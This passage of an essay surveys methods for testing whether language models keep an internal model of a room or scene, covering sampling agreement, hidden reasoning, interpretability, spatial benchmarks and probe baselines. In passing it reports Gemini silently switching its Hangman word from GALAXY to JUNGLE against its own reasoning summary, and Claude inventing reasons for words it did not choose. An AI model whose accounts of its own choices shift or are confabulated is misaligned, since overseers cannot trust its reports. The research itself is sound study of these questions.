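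Suppose a chat model has said that it is writing at its desk, but nothing else about the desk. The tester then asks a question such as "What colour is your desk lamp? Answer in one word." The tester samples 100 answers, restoring exactly the same conversation before each one. This includes the model's own earlier sentences, because "my cluttered desk" and "my desk" could lead to different answers.

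If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the different answers, agreement is the sum of their squares:

A = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

If the answers are 40 per cent green, 30 per cent white, 20 per cent black and 10 per cent brass, then A = 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30, the probability that two answers drawn at random will match. A is 1 if the model always gives the same colour and 0.1 if it uses ten colours equally often. Small samples inflate the estimate. With *n* answers, the average estimate is A + (1 − A)/*n*, so a true agreement of 0.30 comes out at about 0.335 with 20 answers and 0.307 with 100.

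Temperature, the setting that controls how often software picks less likely tokens, has a much larger effect. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, so agreement is 1 even if green is only slightly more likely than white. Zhang, Chen and colleagues make the same point in *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) about treating a repeated answer as evidence of an early decision. In the number game, GPT-4o answered "yes" to 7 about 60 per cent of the time at temperature 1 and about 90 per cent at 0.1. The tester should therefore sample at temperature 1 or, with an open-weight model, read the probabilities of the answers directly.

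Many chat models will say they have no lamp. The tester should report these denials separately instead of dropping them. If a model denies having a lamp 95 times and says "green" the other five times, the five answers agree, but it would be odd to say that the model has settled on a green lamp.

The tester then repeats everything with perhaps 20 openings that differ only in details that reveal nothing about the room, such as the greeting or the user's first name. If the answers have shares p₁, p₂, … under one opening and q₁, q₂, … under another, the agreement between the two openings is p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …, the probability that one answer from each will match. The tester averages this over all pairs of openings and compares the average with the agreement within each opening.

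| Agreement within one opening | Agreement across openings | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | No particular lamp, and the same spread of answers every time |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | A stock answer |
| 0.95 | 0.30 | Something in each opening settles the colour |

Only the last pattern looks like a commitment to a particular lamp. Even then, the network may have computed the colour from the opening only after it reached the question. Rewording the question helps to check this. Shkolnikov used eight versions of the question about the secret choice. If "What colour is your desk lamp?" gives green and "Describe your desk lamp" gives brass, the question is influencing the choice. If the answer stays the same across wordings, the activations from before the question are worth examining.

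The tester also needs a control in which the lamp's color is set in advance. Adding "Your desk lamp is green" to the system prompt should bring agreement close to 1, as it did for Shkolnikov's option 8. If it doesn't, the question is too vague or the model isn't using the prompt, and low agreement in other cases would be weak evidence that the lamp had no set color.

Low agreement about a lamp would not show that the network had no scene model. The model might include a home office without specifying whether it has a lamp. The tester should therefore ask about the kind of room and the main furniture as well as small details.

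### Hidden reasoning

Many chat models write out reasoning that users never see, or see only in summary. If that reasoning mentions a green lamp and stays in the model's input, the network can reread it. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* had already pointed out that a hidden monologue would easily keep the object fixed in a game of twenty questions. Baldelli and colleagues measured the effect by letting the Hangman hosts keep either all their earlier reasoning or a short private note that a separate step updated after each turn.

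| Model | Visible conversation only | All reasoning kept | Short private note |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% | 98% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% | 92% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% | 100% |

*Share of 50 Hangman games in which the model confirmed only its own word, from Baldelli and colleagues.*

The note usually took up fewer than 100 tokens, so a few saved notes like Claudius's would be enough to keep an invented room consistent.

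Reasoning can also make a model's choice look lasting when it isn't, because standard chat interfaces discard the reasoning between turns. When Baldelli and colleagues played Hangman with Gemini 3 in November 2025, its reasoning summary showed it choosing GALAXY. After the player guessed the letter A, the next summary gave the secret word as JUNGLE, and Gemini replied that there was no A. A tester who had read only the first summary would have wrongly concluded that the word would stay GALAXY.

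Reasoning after the final question causes a different problem, because the model can invent at that point what it was supposed to have chosen earlier. Huang, Sun and colleagues asked models to think of four numbers and follow a mathematical trick, which guarantees that the last number left matches one set aside earlier. Without written reasoning, the best model gave matching numbers in 26 per cent of 150 trials, and most models did so in less than 6 per cent. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, gave matching numbers in all 150. The researchers had scripted its replies up to the final question, so it probably made up four numbers after that question and worked through the trick. A model could likewise produce a coherent room that did not exist before the final question.

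With an open-weight model, the tester can run the lamp test with reasoning switched off, with reasoning kept and with reasoning deleted after each turn. With a commercial model, the tester should at least record whether earlier reasoning remains in the input. If nobody outside the company knows, high agreement could just mean that the model wrote the colour down in its reasoning.

### Unspoken content that models do hold

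Networks can represent a word well before they write it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a method for reading such words from Claude's activations. For each word in the vocabulary, the researchers find the pattern of activity that makes Claude more likely to say that word later. They then check which patterns are active while Claude processes a text.

Rhyme is the clearest example of planning. When Claude writes a rhyming couplet, the pattern for the rhyme word is already active at the start of the line that will end with it. When researchers replaced it with the pattern for a different word, the whole line changed. Claude had therefore chosen the ending, at least provisionally, before writing the words before it.

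Planning a rhyme is consistent with Shkolnikov's argument, because the network can work out the rhyme from the text it already has. If it settles on one word before the line begins, resampling the line from its beginning should usually give the same rhyme. Planning is also more useful in a poem, because a line begun without a chosen ending may be hard to finish, whereas a sentence about a desk can usually be written without choosing the colour of the lamp in advance.

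In another experiment, closer to twenty questions, the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport silently and then name it. Just before the answer, "soccer" was the most active word, and replacing its pattern with the one for "rugby" made Claude answer "rugby". So the sport Claude named came from an internal state that existed before the answer. But a reading taken that late doesn't show that Claude had a sport in mind when it first received the instruction.

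*Hidden Commitment* (2026) found similar timing in models choosing between two documents that supported different answers. A probe on activations from the answer itself predicted almost perfectly which document Qwen would follow. Probes at the end of the prompt and at the start of the response did much worse.

Commitments made before the model states them are easier to find when the task has a correct answer. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3-4B work through simple arithmetic problems, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and give a verdict at the end. At each step, they compared the probabilities the model would give to "yes" and "no" if it had to answer then. On average, the preference settled on the eventual answer 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict became readable. This measured which answer the model would give, even when that answer was wrong. The result may not apply to an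 invented room, because nothing in a chat determines details such as the colour of an imaginary lamp.

Anthropic's earlier study, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model consults its past activations when someone asks what it meant to say. The researchers showed Claude a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and filled in its answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When they asked about the word, Claude usually called it an accident. They then repeated the conversation with a vector for "bread" added to Claude's activations before the forced answer, and Claude often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it.

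The researchers ran this test on 50 pairs of sentences and words, and the effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Adding the vector after the forced answer did not have the same effect, so Claude's later judgement depended partly on its activations before the word appeared. A room that existed before it was described would have to affect later answers in the same way, but here the researchers had supplied the content. Claude's invented reasons also suggest that a model's answer may be unreliable if it is asked whether it was already picturing its lamp. In a related test, Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named an added concept only about 20 per cent of the time, even with the best settings.

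Models can also keep a concept active while they write about something else. In the same study, researchers told Claude to think about aquariums while copying an unrelated sentence, and its activations moved towards the vector for "aquariums". In the global workspace experiments, Claude copied a sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2, and the patterns for "nine" and then "seven" became active although neither word appeared in its output. The instructions supplied both the aquariums and the calculation, so these results show that Claude can hold and use content from its input without writing it out, but not that it can invent a detail and keep it.

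### From a word to a room

Anthropic's examples are mostly single concepts, such as a sport, a number or a rhyme word. Its method can read only single-token words, and it found that the network holds a few dozen of these at a time. That might be enough to list the contents of a small room, but the list wouldn't show how they were arranged. The same patterns for "desk", "lamp" and "window" would be active whether the desk stood under the window or against the opposite wall. They could also be active only because the network was about to write a typical sentence about an office.

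A room that exists before it is described must also have many details fixed at once. Suppose a tester asks about ten details in separate branches, and agreement on each is 0.9, which would be high for a single detail. The chance that two sets of answers match on all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so they would usually differ on at least one detail. Asking for all ten in a single reply would hide this inconsistency, because the model can make each new detail fit the ones it has just written.

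The "bread" experiment suggests a more direct test. A researcher could change the activations while the model is writing that it is at its desk, before anyone asks about the room, to place the desk under the window instead of by the door. If the network had a scene model, later answers in separate branches should agree with the change, even when the question doesn't mention the desk, such as what the model would see if it looked up from its work. As a control, the researcher could make the same change after the question.

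## Testing whether a described room holds together

The lamp test can only measure whether a model's answers agree with each other. When the user has described the room, a tester can also mark many of the answers right or wrong. This needs no access to activations, so it works on any chat model. The hard part is choosing questions that a network without a scene model would get wrong.

### Six questions about one bedroom

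In the bedroom from the earlier example, the user sits at the desk facing the window, with the door behind them, the bookcase on their left and the bed on their right. A network without a scene model could copy a direction from this description or use general knowledge about rooms, for example that pillows are usually on beds.

| Question | Copying | Stock room knowledge | Scene model |
|---|---|---|---|
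| I turn to face the door. Where is the bookcase? | Left | No clear answer | Right |
| A friend stands in the doorway, looking in. On which side of her is the bed? | Right | No clear answer | Right |
| She sits on the windowsill instead, looking in. On which side of her is the bed? | Right | No clear answer | Left |
| There is a pillow on the desk. I turn my chair to face the bookcase. Where is the pillow? | In front | Behind, on the bed | Right |
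| I swap the bed and the bookcase and sit down facing the window. What is on my left? | Bookcase | No clear answer | Bed |
| Is the bed nearer the window or the door? | No clear answer | Whichever is more usual | Impossible to tell |

The second question sounds harder than the first, but it can't show whether a model is copying, because the friend in the doorway faces the same way as the user did and copying gives the correct answer. Moving her to the windowsill fixes this. The pillow question is the most useful of the six because each method gives a different answer. The description doesn't answer the last question, so a model that confidently picks the window is relying on something other than the description.

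A model's answers can also be wrong but consistent with each other. If it always puts the bed on the left and the bookcase on the right when they are actually the other way round, it may still be tracking a mirrored version of the room accurately. The tester should therefore record both how many answers are right and whether any single layout fits all of them.

Suppose the tester asks what is ahead, behind, left and right, each in a separate copy of the conversation. Answers picked at random from the four objects could form 4⁴ = 256 sets. Only 24 of these, about 9 per cent, use each object once and so fit some layout. If the tester asks the same four questions again after a quarter turn, only 24 of the 65,536 possible sets of eight answers fit, or 0.04 per cent.

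### Changing the words without changing the room

Some changes to the description should not change the model's answers. The tester can mention the bed first instead of last, write "to my right is the bed" instead of "the bed is on my right", or call the bed a wardrobe throughout. A made-up word such as "blicket" is better than "wardrobe", because nobody has written about where blickets usually stand. If the answers change, the model was relying on the wording.

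The tester can also make changes that should alter the answers, by moving the furniture one piece at a time and asking about the room after each move. A model that only copies the original description will misplace a piece as soon as it has been moved. A model that tracks the room but mishandles 5 per cent of moves would still be right about 60 per cent of the time after ten moves (0.95¹⁰), assuming later moves never corrected earlier mistakes. A gradual decline in accuracy is therefore better evidence of tracking than a single overall score.

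In *Evaluating Language Models as Spatial Priors for Object-Goal Navigation*, Miura (2026) tested two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, and found that word order can matter a great deal. Miura wrote out real rooms as lists of objects with coordinates and compared the probability each model gave to the real list and to an altered copy. When the copy had its fixtures moved away from the walls, Qwen gave the real kitchen a higher probability in about 95 per cent of cases.

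Pulling the fixtures off the walls made a kitchen about 650 times less probable, but this may not show knowledge of kitchens, because putting the objects in alphabetical order, which moved nothing, typically made a kitchen about 9,000 times more probable. Qwen also gave a higher probability to offices with all the furniture piled in the middle than to 97 per cent of real offices. Miura suggests this is likely because piled-up objects have similar coordinates, and repetitive numbers are easier to predict.

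A fairer comparison is between moving one object 10 centimetres along its wall and moving it 10 centimetres away from the wall, because both moves change the same amount of text. Qwen ranked the real kitchen above the altered one 71 per cent of the time when the object moved along the wall and 89 per cent when it moved away. That 18-point gap is much better evidence that Qwen is sensitive to geometry than the original 95 per cent. There was almost no gap for bathrooms, perhaps because the fixtures are so large for the room that a small move still leaves them near the wall.

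### A bathtub in the kitchen

An ordinary bedroom is a poor test because models know so much about ordinary bedrooms. Miura also asked the two models to generate 200 rooms of each of four types. The frequency of each object matched real rooms of the same type fairly well, with correlations of 0.75 for Qwen and 0.67 for Gemma, while correlations with other room types were close to zero. The models did much worse on placement. Real rooms differ in how much of the furniture stands near the walls, and the generated rooms barely reproduced these differences (a slope of 0.03 for Qwen and 0.23 for Gemma, where 1 would be a full match).

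Unusual rooms help show whether a model is using the user's description or this stock knowledge. Suppose the user says that the bathtub is in the kitchen, next to the oven. Asking whether someone in the bath could reach the oven is a better test than asking where the bathtub is, which the model could answer by copying. In most homes, the person in the bath could not reach the oven.

The tester should also ask about things that the odd detail leaves open, such as where the toilet is. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) reports two opposite failures by GPT-4o and other models on questions like which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. Sometimes the models ignored the premise and relied on stored facts, and sometimes they followed the prompt blindly. A model that made the second mistake about the kitchen might conclude that the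 toilet is next to the fridge.

*SpatialText* (Jiang, Qin and Li, 2026) gives a good example of stock knowledge getting in the way. Models were asked which way a person's left side points when they are lying on their back with their head to the north. The correct answer is east, but models often answered west, which is where "left" is on a map. *Large Language Models Are Challenged by Habitat-Centered Reasoning* (Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy, 2024) reports a related problem from tests of 16 models, with questions such as which way a knife's handle points when the knife is in a glass. The models were strongly biased towards an object's usual orientation, even when the question described a different one.

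### Two histories, one room

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned this sort of checking into a formal test. It applies to any world with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, which computer scientists call a deterministic finite automaton. In the bedroom, the state could be the direction the user is facing, which gives four states, with a quarter turn leading from one to the next.

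Two right turns leave the user facing the door, and so do two left turns. Anything that can truthfully follow one of these histories can follow the other, so a model should accept the same continuations after both. Vafa and colleagues call this compression. They use "distinction" for cases where the histories lead to different states and a model should accept some continuations after only one of them. For example, one right turn leaves the user facing the bed, while one left turn leaves the user facing the bookcase.

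Checking only whether the next step is legal would miss most failures. The user can turn left from any position, so a model that wrote "turn left" every time would never make an illegal move. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which the players fill the whole board. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move on more than 99 per cent of boards without keeping any record of the game.

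Their test therefore looks at longer continuations. Let A_room(q) be the continuations that the room allows from state q, and A_model(s) those that the model accepts after history s. The boundary between two states, B_room, is the set of shortest continuations that the room allows from the first state but not the second. B_model is the same thing for what the model accepts after two histories. The test then computes two scores:

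recall = |B_room ∩ (A_model(s₁) \ A_model(s₂))| / |B_room|

precision = |B_model ∩ (A_room(q₁) \ A_room(q₂))| / |B_model|

The backslash means "but not in". Recall is the share of the real differences that the model picks up, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

In a simple example, the only continuations allowed are sentences like "The bed is ahead of you." After one right turn, four of these are true: the bed is ahead, the bookcase behind, the window on the left and the door on the right. All four are false after one left turn. Suppose a model always judges claims about ahead and behind correctly but accepts any claim about left and right. It accepts only two sentences after the right turn that it rejects after the left turn. Both are among the four that should differ, so precision is 1 and recall is 2/4, or 0.5.

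For compression, the two histories lead to the same state, so the model should accept the same continuations after both. A pair scores 1 if the model does so and 0 if it accepts even one continuation after only one history. This standard is strict enough that a model that is mostly right can get a low compression score.

### Manhattan, Othello and three seats

The Manhattan model that Quanta Magazine described comes from Vafa and colleagues, who trained networks from scratch on lists of turns between pairs of intersections, built from records of New York taxi rides. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks through the city. They counted a continuation as accepted if the network gave every step in it a probability above 1 per cent.

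| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 50% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

*Results from Vafa and colleagues, 2024. Next-turn figures are rounded.*

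The researchers created detours by replacing the network's choice with a random legal turn, with the probability shown at each step. Each forced turn still left a way to reach the destination. The shortest routes in the training data average about 40 tokens, so a 1 per cent chance at each step would affect about a third of trips, and about a third of trips failed. The shortest-route network therefore seems to have recovered from hardly any of its detours, although it could find the shortest path 97 per cent of the time without them.

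The random-walk network handled detours far better. It was also larger than the shortest-route network and had more training data, but the same was true of the network trained on altered street lengths, which did no better than the shortest-route network. The variety of routes probably made the difference, since training only on efficient trips does little to teach a network what happens after a wrong turn. Even the random-walk network's map was incoherent. When the researchers tried to reconstruct the streets from its routes, they got streets running in impossible directions.

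Networks trained on Othello showed a similar split. One trained on championship games failed to identify when different openings had led to the same board, and it broke down immediately when the researchers forced unexpected moves. One trained on synthetic games did well on both tests. As with Manhattan, purposeful human behaviour was worse training data than aimless behaviour. Most text about rooms is closer to the championship games, because people describe rooms that make sense and move around them for a reason.

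A seating puzzle for chat models was the closest of these experiments to a room description. Three people sit in three seats, and the model reads clues such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1". GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues determined where everyone sat. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, GPT-4 usually accepted different further clues after each set, giving it a compression score of 0.21. The best score among the eight models was 0.53, for Qwen 1.5 110B. These models date from 2024, so their scores may not apply to current ones. The puzzle would be easy to rerun with a desk, a bed and a bookcase.

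### Text-only scores from 2026

Three benchmarks from the first half of 2026 tested models on spaces described only in words. *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 3,892 questions, mostly multiple choice, based on text versions of indoor and outdoor scenes. Jiang and colleagues asked 485 questions about human descriptions of photographed rooms. They also tested generated scenes, some of which left out facts needed for the answer. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026) used 100 simulated houses and eight languages.

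| Date | Source | Model | Task | Model score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Guo and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | Change of perspective | 73% | 71% |
| | | | Mental rotation | 45% | 68% |
| | | | Layout of a scene | 44.5% | 80% |
| | | | Tracking details | 65% | 72% |
| March 2026 | Jiang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Change of perspective | 86% | Not measured |
| | | | Positions of objects | 75% | Not measured |
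| May 2026 | Pan and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in English | Simple facts about objects | 89% | Not measured |
| | | | Change of viewpoint | 26% | 0% |
| | | | Events that change the scene | 57% | 42% |

None of these scores comes from the strongest models of late 2026, which probably do better. Scores for changing perspective vary widely, from 26 to 86 per cent, partly because the tests use different formats. Guessing scores about 25 per cent on the first two tests, while many of the viewpoint questions in the third require an exact answer.

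Jiang and colleagues conclude that current models rely mainly on which words go together. That fits the smaller models they focused on, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters and often did badly when the viewpoint changed. It fits poorly with the results for the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2, which scored higher on changes of perspective than on the positions of objects. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that models of this size show signs of spatial consistency.

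Pan and colleagues tested 13 models at six levels of difficulty. Every model that could answer the simple questions in a given language scored less than half as well when the viewpoint changed. GPT-4o scored 32 per cent on viewpoint questions in English, and Gemma 3 27B scored 29 per cent. Models usually scored higher on questions about events that change the scene, so the questions didn't get harder at every level.

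Results on individual tasks show that an average can be misleading. Qwen2.5-7B scored 90 per cent in English on a yes-or-no check of whether a rotation was consistent, but between 0 and 3 per cent in most other languages. An internal model of the scene shouldn't depend that much on the language of the question, so the English score probably reflected a pattern in the answers. Falcon3-10B passed 54 per cent of the questions about events, but only 5.6 per cent of the events it listed were correct.

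At the top level, models had to write out the whole scene as a graph of objects and what contains them. All 13 were better at naming the objects than at linking them. Llama 3.1 8B scored 87 out of 100 for objects and 53 for links. Miura also found, using a very different test, that models handle the contents of a room more easily than their arrangement.

### Predicting what happens next

A scene model should also update when someone opens a drawer or carries a mug to another room. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, tested this by having language models stand in for a text-based simulation. The model predicts the simulation's output from the events so far and the next action. A prediction counts as correct only if it matches the actual output exactly.

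| Model | Household tasks | Science experiments | Text adventures | Online shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no examples | 35% | 13% | 9% | 46% |
| GPT-5, three examples | 67% | 49% | 44% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 65% | 57% | 18% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77% | 73% | 49% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the simulation | 99.9% | 98.6% | 70.6% | 79.1% |

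*Exact matches with the simulation's next reply, from Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025.*

GPT-5 can't have learned how drawers work from three examples, so much of its improvement on household tasks must come from learning how the simulation words its replies. The scores without examples therefore underestimate how well these models can follow a scene. Exact matching is especially likely to mark correct answers wrong in the text adventures, where several sentences can describe the same state.

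The small Qwen model became almost perfect at household tasks after training on about 40,000 recorded sessions. For these tasks, it also received a full description of the starting state, including details a player couldn't see. This shows that a small network can learn the rules of a simulated home very well. It is weaker evidence about an ordinary chat model, which hasn't been trained this way on the user's room.

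One correct reply doesn't guarantee a coherent session, because small mistakes can build up. The researchers had other models complete tasks inside Qwen's imitation of the simulation, then replayed the same actions in the real one. They divided the success rate of the replayed actions by the rate those models achieved when working in the real simulation from the start:

consistency ratio = success rate when replayed / success rate in the real simulation

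A ratio near 1 means the imitation was a good enough substitute for planning. The average was 0.96 for household tasks, 0.91 for science experiments and 0.92 for text adventures, but only 0.67 for online shopping, where the range of products and pages is much wider. Because the ratio compares overall rates, it can be near 1 even if the imitation made one task easier and another harder. It is still a much better test than checking single replies, because losing track of a mug would often ruin the rest of the plan.

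### When the floor plan is on the page

Written reasoning can store a floor plan, as it stored the secret word in Hangman. A model might write that the window is north and the bed is east, that the user now faces west, and so east is behind them. Each line takes only a simple step from the lines before it, whereas a model that answers immediately has to work out the whole turn in its activations.

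Models can score much higher when they reason in writing before answering. On Pan and colleagues' English viewpoint questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 10 per cent when it answered directly and 43 per cent when prompted to think step by step. Its score of 26 per cent in the earlier table is roughly the average of the two. In Guo and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-V3.2's reasoning mode raised its score from 33 to 47 per cent on changes of perspective and from 39 to 55 per cent on tracking details.

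Vira and Harris (2026), in *Spatial Competence Benchmark*, tested GPT-5.2 on geometry problems rather than described rooms, and varied how much it could write, including its hidden reasoning. It scored 4 per cent with a limit of 1,024 tokens and 76 per cent with a limit of 32,768. Doubling the limit again brought no improvement. Some failures at the lowest limit may be answers that ran out of space, so the 4 per cent doesn't measure what GPT-5.2 could work out silently.

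Step-by-step reasoning doesn't always help. When Pan and colleagues asked for it, Qwen2.5-7B's score on the viewpoint questions fell by 16 points. Reasoning also made most models worse at producing the scene graph in the required format. For Mistral 7B, the share of graphs that a program could read fell from 70 to 7 per cent. A tester who saw only the final score might mistake these formatting failures for the model losing track of the house.

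It is best to ask each question twice, once with reasoning and once with reasoning switched off and a one-word answer required. Correct one-word answers across turns, swaps and odd layouts are hard to explain without some internal record of the room. If the model succeeds only when it reasons, and its weights are open, the tester can change "the bed is east" to "the bed is west" in the written reasoning and let the model continue. If the answer changes to match, the model was using the layout written in its reasoning.

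### What a wrong answer can mean

Pan and colleagues also gave their questions to at least three native speakers of each language. The participants couldn't take notes, and skipped questions counted as wrong. They scored 0 per cent on questions about changes of viewpoint in all eight languages, though they could presumably keep track of where things are when they turn round in a real room. Pan and colleagues attribute the scores to the limits of working memory when a scene is described only in text, but such uniform zeros also suggest that the questions or the marking were too strict.

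A network can also have a record of the scene and fail to use it. The clearest recent example is *S-Mind* (2026), a study of models that look at images. Researchers read the positions of objects from a model's activations and calculated the new viewpoint themselves. In several released systems, this gave better answers than the model's own by 19 to 37 percentage points. The models had recorded the positions but often made mistakes when calculating how the view would change after a turn.

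Sometimes the wording of the test is ambiguous. "The lamp is to the left of the bed" could mean the left side for someone lying in the bed or for someone looking at it from the door. If a model consistently uses the meaning the tester didn't intend, its answers will be wrong but will fit a single layout, like those for the mirrored room. The tester can avoid this by using compass directions or by saying whose left it is.

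Wrong answers can also help show whether a model is using the layout of a scene. *4MT-VLM* (2026) asked models to match a scene with a picture of it, often taken from another angle. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 100 per cent for the easiest angle and 10 per cent for the hardest. Across all the models, the mistakes were spread almost evenly over the three wrong pictures, as they would be if the choice had nothing to do with the layout. When people made mistakes, they chose the picture closest to the right one 10 times out of 14.

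## Setting the baseline: what the wording alone gives away

A probe that correctly predicts which side the bed is on 98 per cent of the time may only be detecting phrases like "the bed on my right", because the activations also encode much of the description's wording.

Classifiers that use only the text can even beat probes. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) compared the two using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier that counted words and pairs of words scored 0.981 at recognising jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safety rules), while a probe on the language model Qwen-3B scored 0.932. The probe did better at telling whether a text was positive or negative, scoring 0.966 against the classifier's 0.834, since sarcasm and negation are hard to catch by counting words. The probe was at a slight disadvantage in the comparison because the researchers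 had carried it over from another model without any new labels.

### Floor, ceiling and the range between them

In *How High Is 0.6?* (October 2026), Garg proposed comparing every probe score with two reference points. The floor is the best score possible using only simple features of the input, such as word counts, and the researcher has to state which features count as simple. The ceiling is the best score possible using the whole input.

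For numerical targets, these scores are values of R², the share of the target's variation that a prediction explains. If T is the target, O the simple features and I the whole input, then

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

Here Var(T | O) is the uncertainty about the target that remains for someone who knows only the simple features, and E averages it over all the examples. For categories like left and right, accuracy takes the place of R². The normalised score is the share of the range between floor and ceiling that the probe recovers:

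normalised score = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A normalised score of 0 means that the probe did only as well as the simple features, and 1 means that it recovered everything the input reveals about the target. A probe can also score below the floor, which makes the normalised score negative.

Very different probe scores can be similar on this scale. Garg's probe on scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, scored 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. A simple technical measurement alone scored 0.60 on the first and 0.13 on the second, so the probe recovered 57 and 52 per cent of the range, respectively.

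The range between floor and ceiling can vanish in two ways, and then we can learn almost nothing about the network from the probe's score. One is that the probe's target doesn't depend on anything the network has to infer, so the floor rises to the ceiling. In the bedroom example, the network has to infer which way the user is facing after a turn. If the target is instead whether the room contains a bed, the turn makes no difference and the wording alone gives the answer.

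The other is that the input no longer contains enough information for the network to infer the answer, so the best possible score falls to the baseline. If the user writes only "I turn to face something else", nobody can say where the bed is now. Even a network with a perfect scene model would predict the bed's position no better than the simple features do.

Garg shows that a raw score can mislead in the second case. Small networks learned to pool the results of several studies, which required them to infer how much the studies really differed. When Garg gave the largest network noisier studies, its error rose twelvefold and a probe's raw score fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The normalised score, however, rose from 0.78 to 0.82, because the ceiling had fallen from 0.82 to 0.47 while the floor had risen only from 0.01 to 0.09. The drop in the raw score was therefore not good evidence that the network's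 internal record had got worse. Similarly, a probe could score lower on vague room descriptions than on precise ones even if the network is no worse at tracking the vague ones.

### Othello-GPT

Board games suit this method because the moves fully determine the position, so the ceiling is exactly 1. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs flip to the other colour. A disc can flip many times, so it may no longer be the colour of the player who placed it.

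Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each move was a token for one of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. The network was never shown a board or the rules. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before. It did nearly as well when trained without the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, so it hadn't simply memorised games.

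They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, not much better than the roughly 27 per cent for probes on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks, got the error down to 1.7 per cent. Mitchell explains in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that this wasn't convincing, because a probe that powerful could itself work out the board from a compressed list of the moves.

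In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) solved this problem by changing the labels. Their linear probes predicted whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it was black or white. Accuracy rose from about 75 per cent to as much as 99.6 per cent. Othello-GPT predicts moves for black and white alternately, and seems to record ownership the same way for both. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "theirs" on the next, so a linear probe can't easily read its colour. Mitchell found this result much more persuasive and, working with collaborators, tried and failed to disprove it.

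Garg calculated floors for both sets of labels from simple facts about the moves, without working out any flips. The richest set of facts included who placed each disc and how long ago, so it described the board as it would look if no disc had ever flipped.

| Simple features | Floor for colour | Normalised score, linear colour probe | Normalised score, nonlinear colour probe | Floor for mine or theirs | Normalised score, linear mine-or-theirs probe |
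|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square and move number | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Also the latest moves | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Also who placed each disc, and when | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

*Results for Othello-GPT from Garg, 2026. The probes' accuracies were 0.74 (linear, colour), 0.89 (nonlinear, colour) and 0.99 (linear, mine or theirs).*

With the richest features, the linear colour probe's normalised score is

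(0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30

The mine-or-theirs probe recovers (0.99 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) = 0.95 of what the flips add, or 0.92 using Garg's unrounded figures. This is good evidence that the activations record the actual board. The colour probe's 74 per cent is below the 81 per cent baseline, so it is not evidence about flips either way.

The score for colour is negative partly because Garg calculated the 0.80 floor with decision trees, which are more powerful than a linear probe. With linear methods throughout, the floor is 0.76 and the normalised score is −0.07, which is close to zero. Garg also tested whether adding the activations to the simple features improved a linear probe's accuracy. It made no difference for colour but raised accuracy by 18 percentage points for "mine or theirs".

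Even a normalised score of 0.92 doesn't show how the network works out the flips. Mitchell describes a later analysis that found neurons implementing narrow rules, such as updating three particular squares if a player has just taken A4 and the next two squares are occupied. Garg's simple features include no such rules, and adding some would raise the baseline and lower the normalised score, so Othello-GPT may be combining many rough rules instead of using one general method.

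### Why New York City fails

Garg applied the same method to a well-known claim that language models contain a map of the world. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran tens of thousands of place names through Meta's Llama-2 models and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations at the end of its name. Garg's baseline uses only the name's spelling, counting every sequence of two to four characters.

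| Places | Spelling floor | Probe, 7B model | Probe, 70B model | Normalised score, 7B | Normalised score, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
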